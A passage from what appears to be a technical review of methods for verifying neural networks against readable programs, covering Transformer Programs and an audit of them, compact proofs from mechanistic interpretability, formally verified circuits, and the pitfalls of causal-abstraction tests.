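The shield also helps when safety requirements change. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees and tightened the limit to 30. The network alone exceeded the new limit 41 times in simulation. Without retraining the network, they fitted and verified a new program for the tighter limit, and this program prevented all 41 violations.

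The guarantee depends on the equations of motion, which both the proof and the predictions use. Zhu and colleagues simplify these equations to polynomials and advance them in steps of a hundredth of a second. Their method can allow for disturbances of limited size, but if the equations are wrong by more than that limit, the shield may approve an action that takes the system out of the region. The method also needs a precise definition of an unsafe state.

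### Networks designed to become code

Another way to ensure that a program matches a network is to design the network so that it converts directly into a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this for transformers. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its output to the same vectors, so the outputs overlap and are hard to separate. A Transformer Program instead gives each output its own slot, which acts as a named variable.

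Each attention head reads one variable at the current position and another at each of the other positions. A learned table maps each value of the first variable to the matching value of the second. The head then copies a value from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the text if nothing matches. Some heads count the matches instead. The feed-forward layers act as lookup tables.

These are all-or-nothing choices, but the usual training methods need quantities that change gradually, so training starts with weighted mixtures of the options and slowly concentrates the weight on one of them. At the end, it keeps the most likely option for each choice, and a fixed procedure translates the network into Python. Friedman and colleagues describe the code as functionally identical to the network, so the two give the same outputs by construction. Their programs could sort short lists,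 check whether brackets match, pick out names in text and classify sentences.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, proposed a related design, the Discrete Transformer, which works with ordinary numbers instead of categories. Its attention heads only fetch values, and small networks with two inputs do the arithmetic. After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always looking one position back or picking the largest recent value. They then search for a formula that fits each small network. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, this gave

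yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

which is correct for all four combinations of bits.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored 0.98 on balanced brackets and 0.02 on the motion of a charged particle in a magnetic field. The link between program and network is weaker than in a Transformer Program, because Zhang and colleagues fit the patterns and formulas to recorded behaviour. They also ignore heads that match no pattern, because they found that these heads had no effect on the tasks they tested.

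Ordinary transformers can be converted too, but only by giving up either readability or exactness. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, proved that a GPT-2-style transformer has an exact translation into a simple programming language if a linear formula can replace the steps that rescale its vectors. The translation has a variable for every path through the network, so it grows exponentially with the network's size. To make it readable, Huang and colleagues remove parts that have little effect and replace others with standard operations. They count the result as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs, so a faithful program may still differ from the network on one input in ten. The method often produced short programs for small transformers that could handle inputs longer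 than those in training, but it failed on transformers that could not.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) learn programs directly from examples, without a network. The programs are in C-RASP, a counting-based language designed to describe what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation whenever the closing ones outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the string if there were no violations and the final counts are equal. The learning algorithm makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that reduce its errors or its size.

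A tool called Kind2 can then prove properties of such a program for inputs of every length, which is much stronger than checking all inputs up to some limit. Jiang and colleagues gave their system programs for 18 languages. For 15 of them, it found a smaller program and proved the two equivalent within five minutes per language. In a harder test, the system had to learn from examples while provably satisfying a partial specification, and it succeeded on 11.

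This work shows that a reference system can be easy to audit, but it does not link that system to any particular transformer. C-RASP also cannot express some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's.

### An audit of Transformer Programs

In October 2026, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke published *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, an audit of Transformer Programs. They trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and scored them on whole answers as well as on single output positions. They searched the best models for errors, either with a solver or by trying every input up to a certain length. They also changed the training for several tasks to fix the failures they found.

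| Task | Positions correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) | Whole answers, final version (%) | Error found in final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
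| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |

The first two columns show that a score for single positions can be misleading. The original addition program got three quarters of the positions right but fewer than 3 per cent of the sums, partly because the per-position score also counts filler symbols after the answer. The two scores for frequency ranking are not directly comparable, because the later test set contained more ties.

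A program can get every whole answer right on sampled tests and still make errors on other inputs. The histogram task is to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The original program answered every sampled test correctly, but given seven copies of 4, it returned six at every position instead of seven.

The reason is visible in the code. The program counts the seven copies correctly, then chooses its answer from a fixed list of labels. The list stops at six because it came from the training data, which had no example with the answer seven.

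Lee and colleagues also found errors that the missing label does not explain. They ran another model of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, which are the lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42. Six of those inputs required the answer seven, for which the model had no label. The other 36 contained a value that occurred six times, and the model did have a label for six. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the domain would miss all 42 failures more than three quarters of the time.

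They then added training examples with large counts and retrained the design from five random starting points. All five new models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, which proves them correct on that domain but not on longer lists.

The sorting program was harder to repair. The original had also scored 100 per cent on its test, but when given six copies of 3, it changed the first to a 1. About 30 retraining runs produced only one model that sorted all 19,530 possible inputs correctly.

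Trying every input does not require readable code and would work equally well for an ordinary transformer with such a small domain. In the histogram case, the code was useful for explaining the failure and suggesting a remedy. The solver does use the program's structure, but it soon became too slow. For the double histogram task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of seven symbols, including a start marker, and did not finish with eight symbols in eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 eight-symbol inputs.

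The audit also shows that the link between a network and its program can fail during the conversion to code. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.50 per cent of whole answers right while it still used mixtures of options, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16 per cent. In the program, a head that had been averaging several variables had to pick one, so later components received different information from what they had learned to use. Training the model for longer did not preserve its accuracy, which finished at 56.12 per cent. On the double histogram task, all five models exceeded 99.89 per cent before their choices were final, but only one ended with a perfect score.

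The claim that the code and the network are identical applies only after the network's choices have become discrete. A developer who tests the network before that point and then deploys the code has tested a different system. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the mixed network, the discrete network and the Python program separately. Their result for all 335,922 inputs concerns the discrete networks, so it also depends on a correct conversion to Python.

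### How much capability does readability cost?

On simple control problems, a readable program can perform as well as the network. A tree with a single comparison kept the pole upright on its cart. On harder problems, the program performs worse, is large, or both. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 4 per cent less reward than the network but had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. In all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' problems, the verified program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state than the shielded network did. It took 1,913 steps instead of 681 for the cart and pole, and 514 instead of 146 for a self-driving car.

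The shield is therefore the better choice when the equations of motion are known and the extra computation is acceptable, because it keeps most of the network's performance and still has a proof. A developer who needs a guarantee but can't reliably predict the next state may have to accept the slower program.

Transformer Programs gain readability by limiting what they can compute. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the design requires. Their program for adding two n-digit numbers needs n + 2 layers, because each layer can pass a carry only one column along. Their program for ranking values by frequency uses a lookup table with roughly N^V entries, where N is the length of the input and V is the number of possible values. That is about 262,000 entries for eight positions and six values, and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 positions and 50 values. More efficient programs may exist,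 but these figures suggest why the design has not moved beyond small tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that the Discrete Transformer also gives up expressive power for interpretability, and that some computations would need more layers as the input grows.

Code can also be too long to understand. The frequency-ranking programs were written in ordinary Python, but each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position and found that the program had correctly counted four 4s. It then multiplied this count by learned weights, and the result took 8.6 points from the correct answer, 3, and only 1.4 from the wrong one. They could explain this error but could not recover the full ranking method.

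The network can be worth training even if nobody deploys it. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly failed to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, but they quickly found one by imitating a network. In Bastani and colleagues' cart-and-pole test, a method that learned a decision tree without a finished network to imitate scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER's tree scored the full 200.

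## Can an explanation of a network's internals support a proof about it?

Transformer Programs are designed to be readable, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from an ordinary trained network and try to work out what algorithm its parts carry out. They usually support such an explanation with examples and with experiments that switch off parts of the network. Since 2024, some have tried to turn explanations into proofs. They have used an explanation to shorten a proof about a whole network, proved that a small part of a network agrees with the whole, and rebuilt part of a network so that it provably matches a program.

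### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to test them all, and the networks get 99.92 per cent right on average. The researchers wanted a compact proof, meaning one that establishes a lower bound on this accuracy with far less computing than testing every list.

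The networks' attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. In the list 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent of the attention, slightly more than the three 19s combined. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in roughly one list in 7,000.

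The way attention blends its inputs allows the first reduction in the number of lists to check. Gross and colleagues prove that, for this kind of transformer, they only need to check lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. To cover 5, 9, 30, 12, they check lists such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three values.

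To save more computation, the proofs bound parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, while another part adds 10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The lead is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Moving the second part's average effect for each largest number into the first part before taking the minimums gives 10 again. Knowing where this will help requires a fairly good understanding of the network.

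| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check lists with three values | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Bound parts separately, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Bound parts separately, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found throughout that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

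Nobody has to trust the explanation, because the researchers prove that their calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation returns a low number, possibly zero. The explanation has the same role as the supplier's proof in proof-carrying code.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

The explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but without knowing the signs, one can prove only that the total is at most 1.

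This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. One pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", explains almost all of the product and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification was accurate, but the worst-case combination of the four errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless. To rule out that worst case, they had to multiply out the full matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

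They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, compact proofs will get harder to find as networks get deeper, even where the explanation is good. One possible solution, which they leave to future work, is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof about every input.

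### Testing rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to judge competing explanations. Their networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and must name the one rearrangement with the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) had each explained how networks do this, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the two mechanisms are inconsistent.

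Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights, proposed an explanation that takes in both sets of observations, and turned it into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, find how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

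The idealised network is the reference R, and the last step is the margin rule. The second step takes little computation because the idealised network is symmetric. The lead is the same for every pair, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400.

This proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. For about half of the networks, the bound was close to zero. Wu and colleagues examined the networks' internals and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit the explanation, for example because a quantity that should have been constant varied between neurons. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. The researchers had learned from the failed proofs that their explanation did not cover all of the networks, even though the networks otherwise looked much alike.

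A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network. Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the choices they made in turning the informal explanation into a calculation may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it. Stander and colleagues' intervention experiments were weak evidence for their explanation, because they gave similar results on a network that the explanation could not describe.

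Neither Gross and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues dealt with a transformer's feed-forward block. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained one in transformers that add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 59. The score of a candidate answer c should be highest when c is the right remainder, and cos(k(a + b − c)) has this property for suitable values of k. The block's 512 neurons approximate it by adding up thin rectangles under a curve:

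∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own value of φ. The error of such a sum depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so Yip and colleagues could bound it from the weights without running all 3,481 pairs. They counted the bound as informative if it was smaller than the quantity itself. That is a low bar, and the bound covers the feed-forward block, not the accuracy of the whole transformer.

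### Circuits that provably agree with the network

A less ambitious goal is to find the part of a network that matters for a task, called a circuit, and prove that it agrees with the whole network. Researchers usually test a candidate circuit by "patching" every component outside it, which means setting the component's output to zero, to its average, or to a value recorded on another input. They then check whether the network's answers stay the same. A circuit that passes may still fail on slightly different inputs or with a different patch.

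Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these spot checks with three guarantees:

- Input robustness: for every input in a small region around each chosen example, the circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's.
- Patching robustness: the scores on the chosen examples stay within δ whatever values the other components take, provided that some input in a given region could produce those values.
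- Minimality: the circuit has no parts to spare.

To prove the first two, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network and pass it to the verifier α,β-CROWN, much as others do to compare a network with a compressed copy. They build the circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the verifier can still prove that the circuit and the network agree.

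They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. The networks were small vision models, including image classifiers. Each component was a single neuron in the digit models and a convolutional filter, which scans an image for a pattern, in the others.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region (%) | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time to find a proved circuit (s) |
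|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| Small colour photographs | 46.5 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

The proved circuits all hold across the region by construction and are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but they take longer to find. The sampled search takes less than a second. The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found with zero or average patches, 33 to 63 per cent kept their agreement when the patch could vary. All the proved circuits did, but on the photographs each took about an hour and a half to find.

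Minimality can be defined in more than one way, because a circuit that breaks when any single component is removed may still work when several are removed together. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁ again, x₁ ⊕ x₂ twice, and a constant 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂. The circuit made of the first three components also returns x₂, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still returns x₂. They prove that a search that removes one component at a time cannot stop at such a circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions on the patches that ensure this property.

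Even then, the circuit need not be unique. The second and fourth components, x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, also combine to give x₂. This circuit and the first component alone are both exact and have no unnecessary parts, but they compute x₂ in different ways. A proof of agreement for one of them would not show an auditor how the network "really" computes x₂. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in a real transformer.

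The main attraction of these guarantees is that they apply to the network as given. But a circuit of 19 filters still consists of learned weights that someone has to audit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a method for finding circuits gives stable results for a particular dataset and kind of disturbance. It warns that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

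### Verifiable Transformers

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries to supply the link and the audit together by proving that a circuit matches a program that people can read. One task is to decide whether a single or a double quotation mark should close an open quotation. Another is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. In both, the program finds the opening mark and copies its type. Somani sets out four properties to prove over a fixed list of prompts:

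- Functional equivalence: the circuit makes the same choice as the program on every prompt.
- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways lead to the same choice.
- Edge necessity: removing any one of the circuit's connections changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal vector changes by up to ε.

The circuit only has to score the right mark above the wrong one. It may score some unrelated word higher than both.

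In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani could verify all four properties directly, with three connections for quotes and six for brackets. Somani then moved to a network the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Somani trained a version with simpler arithmetic, then removed the steps that rescale its vectors, which are hard for a solver to handle. These changes made its predictions only slightly worse. But attention multiplies variables by each other, and at this size the resulting formulas were still intractable.

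The search for small circuits also had problems before any proof began. Somani searched in three rounds, tested the results of each on fresh prompts, and then added those prompts to the material for the next round.

| Round | Prompts used in the search | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
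| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in round A had been perfect on the 256 prompts used to find it. In round C, the bracket circuit had a perfect score but kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so the search had hardly narrowed anything down. The quote circuit in the same round had only 17 connections but missed one prompt. Its perfect scores in the earlier rounds had not ruled out such a miss, because a circuit with an error rate of about 1.2 per cent can still get all 256 prompts right.

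Both tasks use the same algorithm with different symbols, so the difference comes from how this particular network spreads the work across its parts, not from how hard the tasks are. An auditor therefore can't assume that a simple task will have a small circuit.

### Why matching behaviour was not enough

Somani next replaced the attention patterns of two heads in the quote circuit with short programs. Each program sets where the head attends using only the words and their positions, while learned weights still determine what information the head passes on. Training the whole network further brought it to a perfect score. Removing both programs after that did not change any of the network's choices.

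To find out why, Somani switched off the two heads in the original network, before any programs or repairs. It still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. The network already had another way to reach the answer, and the extra training had extended it to the last 24 prompts. The perfect score with programs installed was therefore almost no evidence that the programs worked, since the network would have answered 98 per cent of the prompts correctly even if they were useless. Switching off the whole selected circuit did more damage, leaving 710 correct, where guessing would give 640.

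Somani solved this by freezing every parameter in the network except those through which the two program heads pass on their results. Switching these heads off then also removes everything that training changed, so the network without them must behave exactly as it did before training, with the same 1,256 correct answers. Training therefore cannot create a new way to bypass the programs, though the existing one remains.

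The full network again chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, and so did the circuit alone. Another search over the same prompts showed that one of the two heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the input vectors to the first feed-forward block, from that block to the remaining program head, and from the head to the scores.

### What the proof covers

When a program fixes the attention, the circuit's calculation for any one prompt becomes simple enough to do in exact fractions. Somani verified all four properties for all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding had needed about 494 seconds just to set up a single prompt. Each of the three connections was necessary for 640 prompts, half of the total.

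Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the program's, as Somani acknowledges. The proof adds more for robustness, which concerns infinitely many possible changes. Let u and v be the weights that turn the final vector into the scores of the right and wrong marks. The choice survives any change smaller than

radius = (right score − wrong score) / (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

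If the differences between the weights are 3, −1 and 2, changing every number in the vector by 0.01 can reduce the lead by at most 0.06. A lead of 0.12 therefore survives any change below 0.02. The smallest such radius for the 1,280 prompts was 0.015, above the required 0.01. The vector is deep inside the circuit, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone rewords a prompt.

The proof covers a circuit that Somani built, in a network altered to hold it. Somani does not claim that the original network works this way or contains a three-connection circuit of its own. The proof doesn't cover prompts outside the list, and a solver found a short artificial input there that makes the circuit fail. It also doesn't cover the bracket task at this scale, the choice among all possible next words, or the language model as a whole. The full altered network's 1,280 correct choices are a measurement,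 not part of the proof.

Somani also tried checking explanations without changing the original circuit. The method fits a small ReLU network to the circuit, proposes a program, and uses a solver to find an input on which the program and the ReLU network differ. One program for quotes had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample. After an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program output a double quotation mark and the circuit output a single one. The program was therefore wrong as an explanation of the circuit, even though its answer looks like the sensible one.

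### Programs for attention heads at larger scale

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention with programs in much larger models, but without proofs. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a Python function that produces the same pattern. It cost about $150 to generate programs for all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest with three billion parameters.

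A program's score measures how much its attention weights overlap with the head's real ones. It is the sum of the smaller weight at each position divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. Many heads score below 60 per cent. For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for a different head. This suggests the programs capture common patterns, such as attending to the first word, more than what is specific to each head.

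The researchers then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. Scores on multiple-choice tests held up until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason that Somani's perfect score was. Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the heads instead of replacing them with programs. On the multiple-choice tests, GPT-2 did about equally well either way until roughly half of its heads were gone, and the smaller Llama model did so until about a third were. Many of the best-matched heads apparently had little effect on the test scores. The programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached heads that mattered more.

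Hayes and colleagues describe a large share of the attention in real language models, but their programs are approximate and have no bound on the error. Somani requires exact agreement and has achieved it only for one attention head and one choice between two symbols.

### Can the given network be certified at scale?

Researchers have proved only narrow claims about unmodified language models as large as GPT-2. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. They took 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether each head would keep attending most to the same word if every number in the input vectors changed by up to 0.0005. They proved this for one head in all 60 sentences but for the other in only one, although the earlier researchers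 had described the two heads alike.

Even a change of 0.002 is only about 7 per cent of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so the guarantee does not extend to any other sentence. Past the first layer, Zhang and colleagues also rely on an error term that they estimate from samples and enlarge by a safety factor, so the result there is not a proof.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the approximations that researchers use to interpret large models. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that rebuilds a layer's vector from a short list of active features, which people then label with concepts. Ladner and Althoff bounded the gap between the rebuilt vector and the original in GPT-2, for inputs with words swapped for synonyms. Near the start of the network, a number in the rebuilt vector could be off by nearly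 1, about as much as rewording the sentence changes the model's own vector. The gap grew in later layers. Adversarial attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growth.

Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the proved gap by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next word changes in 21 per cent of cases when one word is replaced by a synonym. They also had to analyse each layer separately, starting from vectors recorded for the altered sentences, because verifiers cannot yet propagate a whole set of inputs through the full model.

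Rebuilding the model avoids some of these obstacles, and it suits a developer who can deploy the altered version. In Somani's case, perplexity rose only modestly, from 24.7 to 25.6. The developer would still be deploying a large opaque network that contains one small verified circuit and an unverified route to the same answers. An auditor who has to vouch for a model already in use cannot rebuild it. Among networks that were not rebuilt, explanations have so far yielded proved bounds on overall accuracy only for those with one layer.

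## When does matching a network to an algorithm count as evidence?

When a network is too large for proofs based on an explanation of its internals, researchers usually test the explanation by experiment. They propose an algorithm, match each of the algorithm's internal variables to part of the network's activity, and check whether changing that activity has the same effect as changing the variable. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In a reduction, the algorithm is the reference R and the causal abstraction relation is the link.

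This link implies that the network and the algorithm give equal outputs, because making no change to either must also have matching effects. If their outputs are equal, every property of the algorithm's answers also holds for the network's answers. Looking inside the network is therefore worthwhile only for claims about how it reaches those answers, such as that it adds numbers by carrying digits rather than recalling sums from its training data. Such a claim, if true, would also give some reason to expect correct answers to untested sums.

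### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing s = a + b and then s + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the algorithm returns 6. On (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace s with the 9 from the other input, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. This replacement is an interchange intervention. The input we run is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source.

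Now take a network with two hidden neurons that returns the value of h₁:

h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

The neurons hold (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source. Copying h₁ from the source makes the network return 15, and copying h₂ leaves its answer at 6, so neither neuron represents s on its own. But the two neurons together store s, because (h₁ + h₂)/2 = a + b and (h₁ − h₂)/2 = c. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3), which converts back to h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6. The network now returns 12, as the algorithm does.

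The alignment map is the rule for converting the neurons' activity into new coordinates. It must be reversible so that we can put the altered activity back into the network. The map in this example is linear because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on D if, for every base and source in D, both give the same answer after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested base-source pairs for which their answers match. If the network scores several possible answers, only its top choice counts.

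One pair is a weak test because an algorithm that adds b + c first would also return 12 in the example (5 + 6 = 11, and 11 + 1 = 12). With the source (4, 5, 0), the original algorithm still returns 12 but the alternative returns 6, so this source distinguishes them.

### Finding the map by training

Nobody can simply read the map off the weights of a large network, so researchers train it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual method, distributed alignment search:

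1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates of the converted activity will stand for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm returns after the swap.
3. Make the matching swap in the network, using the current map.
4. Adjust the map, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more likely.

After many repetitions, they measure the accuracy on pairs that they held back from training.

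Most researchers allow only rotations, a kind of linear map, because they expect networks to encode concepts along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this restriction. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network that can bend the space of activity as well as rotate it.

One test used a small network that takes two pairs of items and returns true if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. When the map from network to algorithm was limited to rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network checks the pairs early and then discards the results. With a more flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables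 depended on the choice of map.

### Why an unlimited map can match anything

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activity that leads to it.
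- The network has room for every variable in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof constructs the map. Because every input produces different activity, we can give each input a serial number. Suppose the base input (1, 2, 3) is number 17 and the source input (4, 5, 6) is number 42. We define the map so that each coordinate of its output holds the input's full serial number. In a layer with two neurons, the map sends the base's activity to (17, 17) and the source's to (42, 42).

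Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activity it converts back to. We can identify both inputs from the mixture, so we know the algorithm would return 12, and we choose an unused activity from which the network also returns 12. There is always one available, because slightly changing an activity that clearly leads to 12 still gives 12. These activities form a continuous region, which the inputs and mixtures cannot fill because there are only countably many of them.

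If the algorithm's variable had been *a* alone, the swap would have required 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and we would have sent the same mixture to an activity that produces 9. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answers and writes them into the map. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that training can find such a map, or that a map fitted to some pairs would work on others.

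The conditions do exclude some networks. The two-neuron network above violates the second, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce (6, 0). No map can match it to the algorithm that adds b and c first, because that algorithm computes 5 for the first of these sources and 4 for the second, while the network's activity is identical for both. Layers of ReLUs can lose information in the same way. Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers almost surely don't lose information, provided they calculate with exact real numbers.

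### Untrained models with perfect scores

In their main language experiment, Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to the other person, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then returns the other name. Swapping in the record from a sentence whose giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

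The experiment used four models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet with the flexible map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised, untrained models of all four sizes with 100 per cent accuracy.

The theorem does not cover these models, because they don't solve the task. They can still score 100 per cent because the score counts only swapped runs. Swapping between two different sentences creates new activity, and training can shape the map so that this activity leads to the right name. If the base and the source were the same sentence, the swap would change nothing, and an untrained model would answer as badly as it does without one.

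A score is evidence that a network uses an algorithm only if networks that don't use it tend to score lower. When untrained models reach 100 per cent, the same score from a trained model is no evidence that it uses the algorithm.

The test sentences in this experiment were new, but they reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the untrained 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm. The trained model still matched perfectly with the flexible map and fairly well with a rotation. Success with new names is therefore evidence that the two models differ, although it does not show that the trained one uses this particular algorithm.

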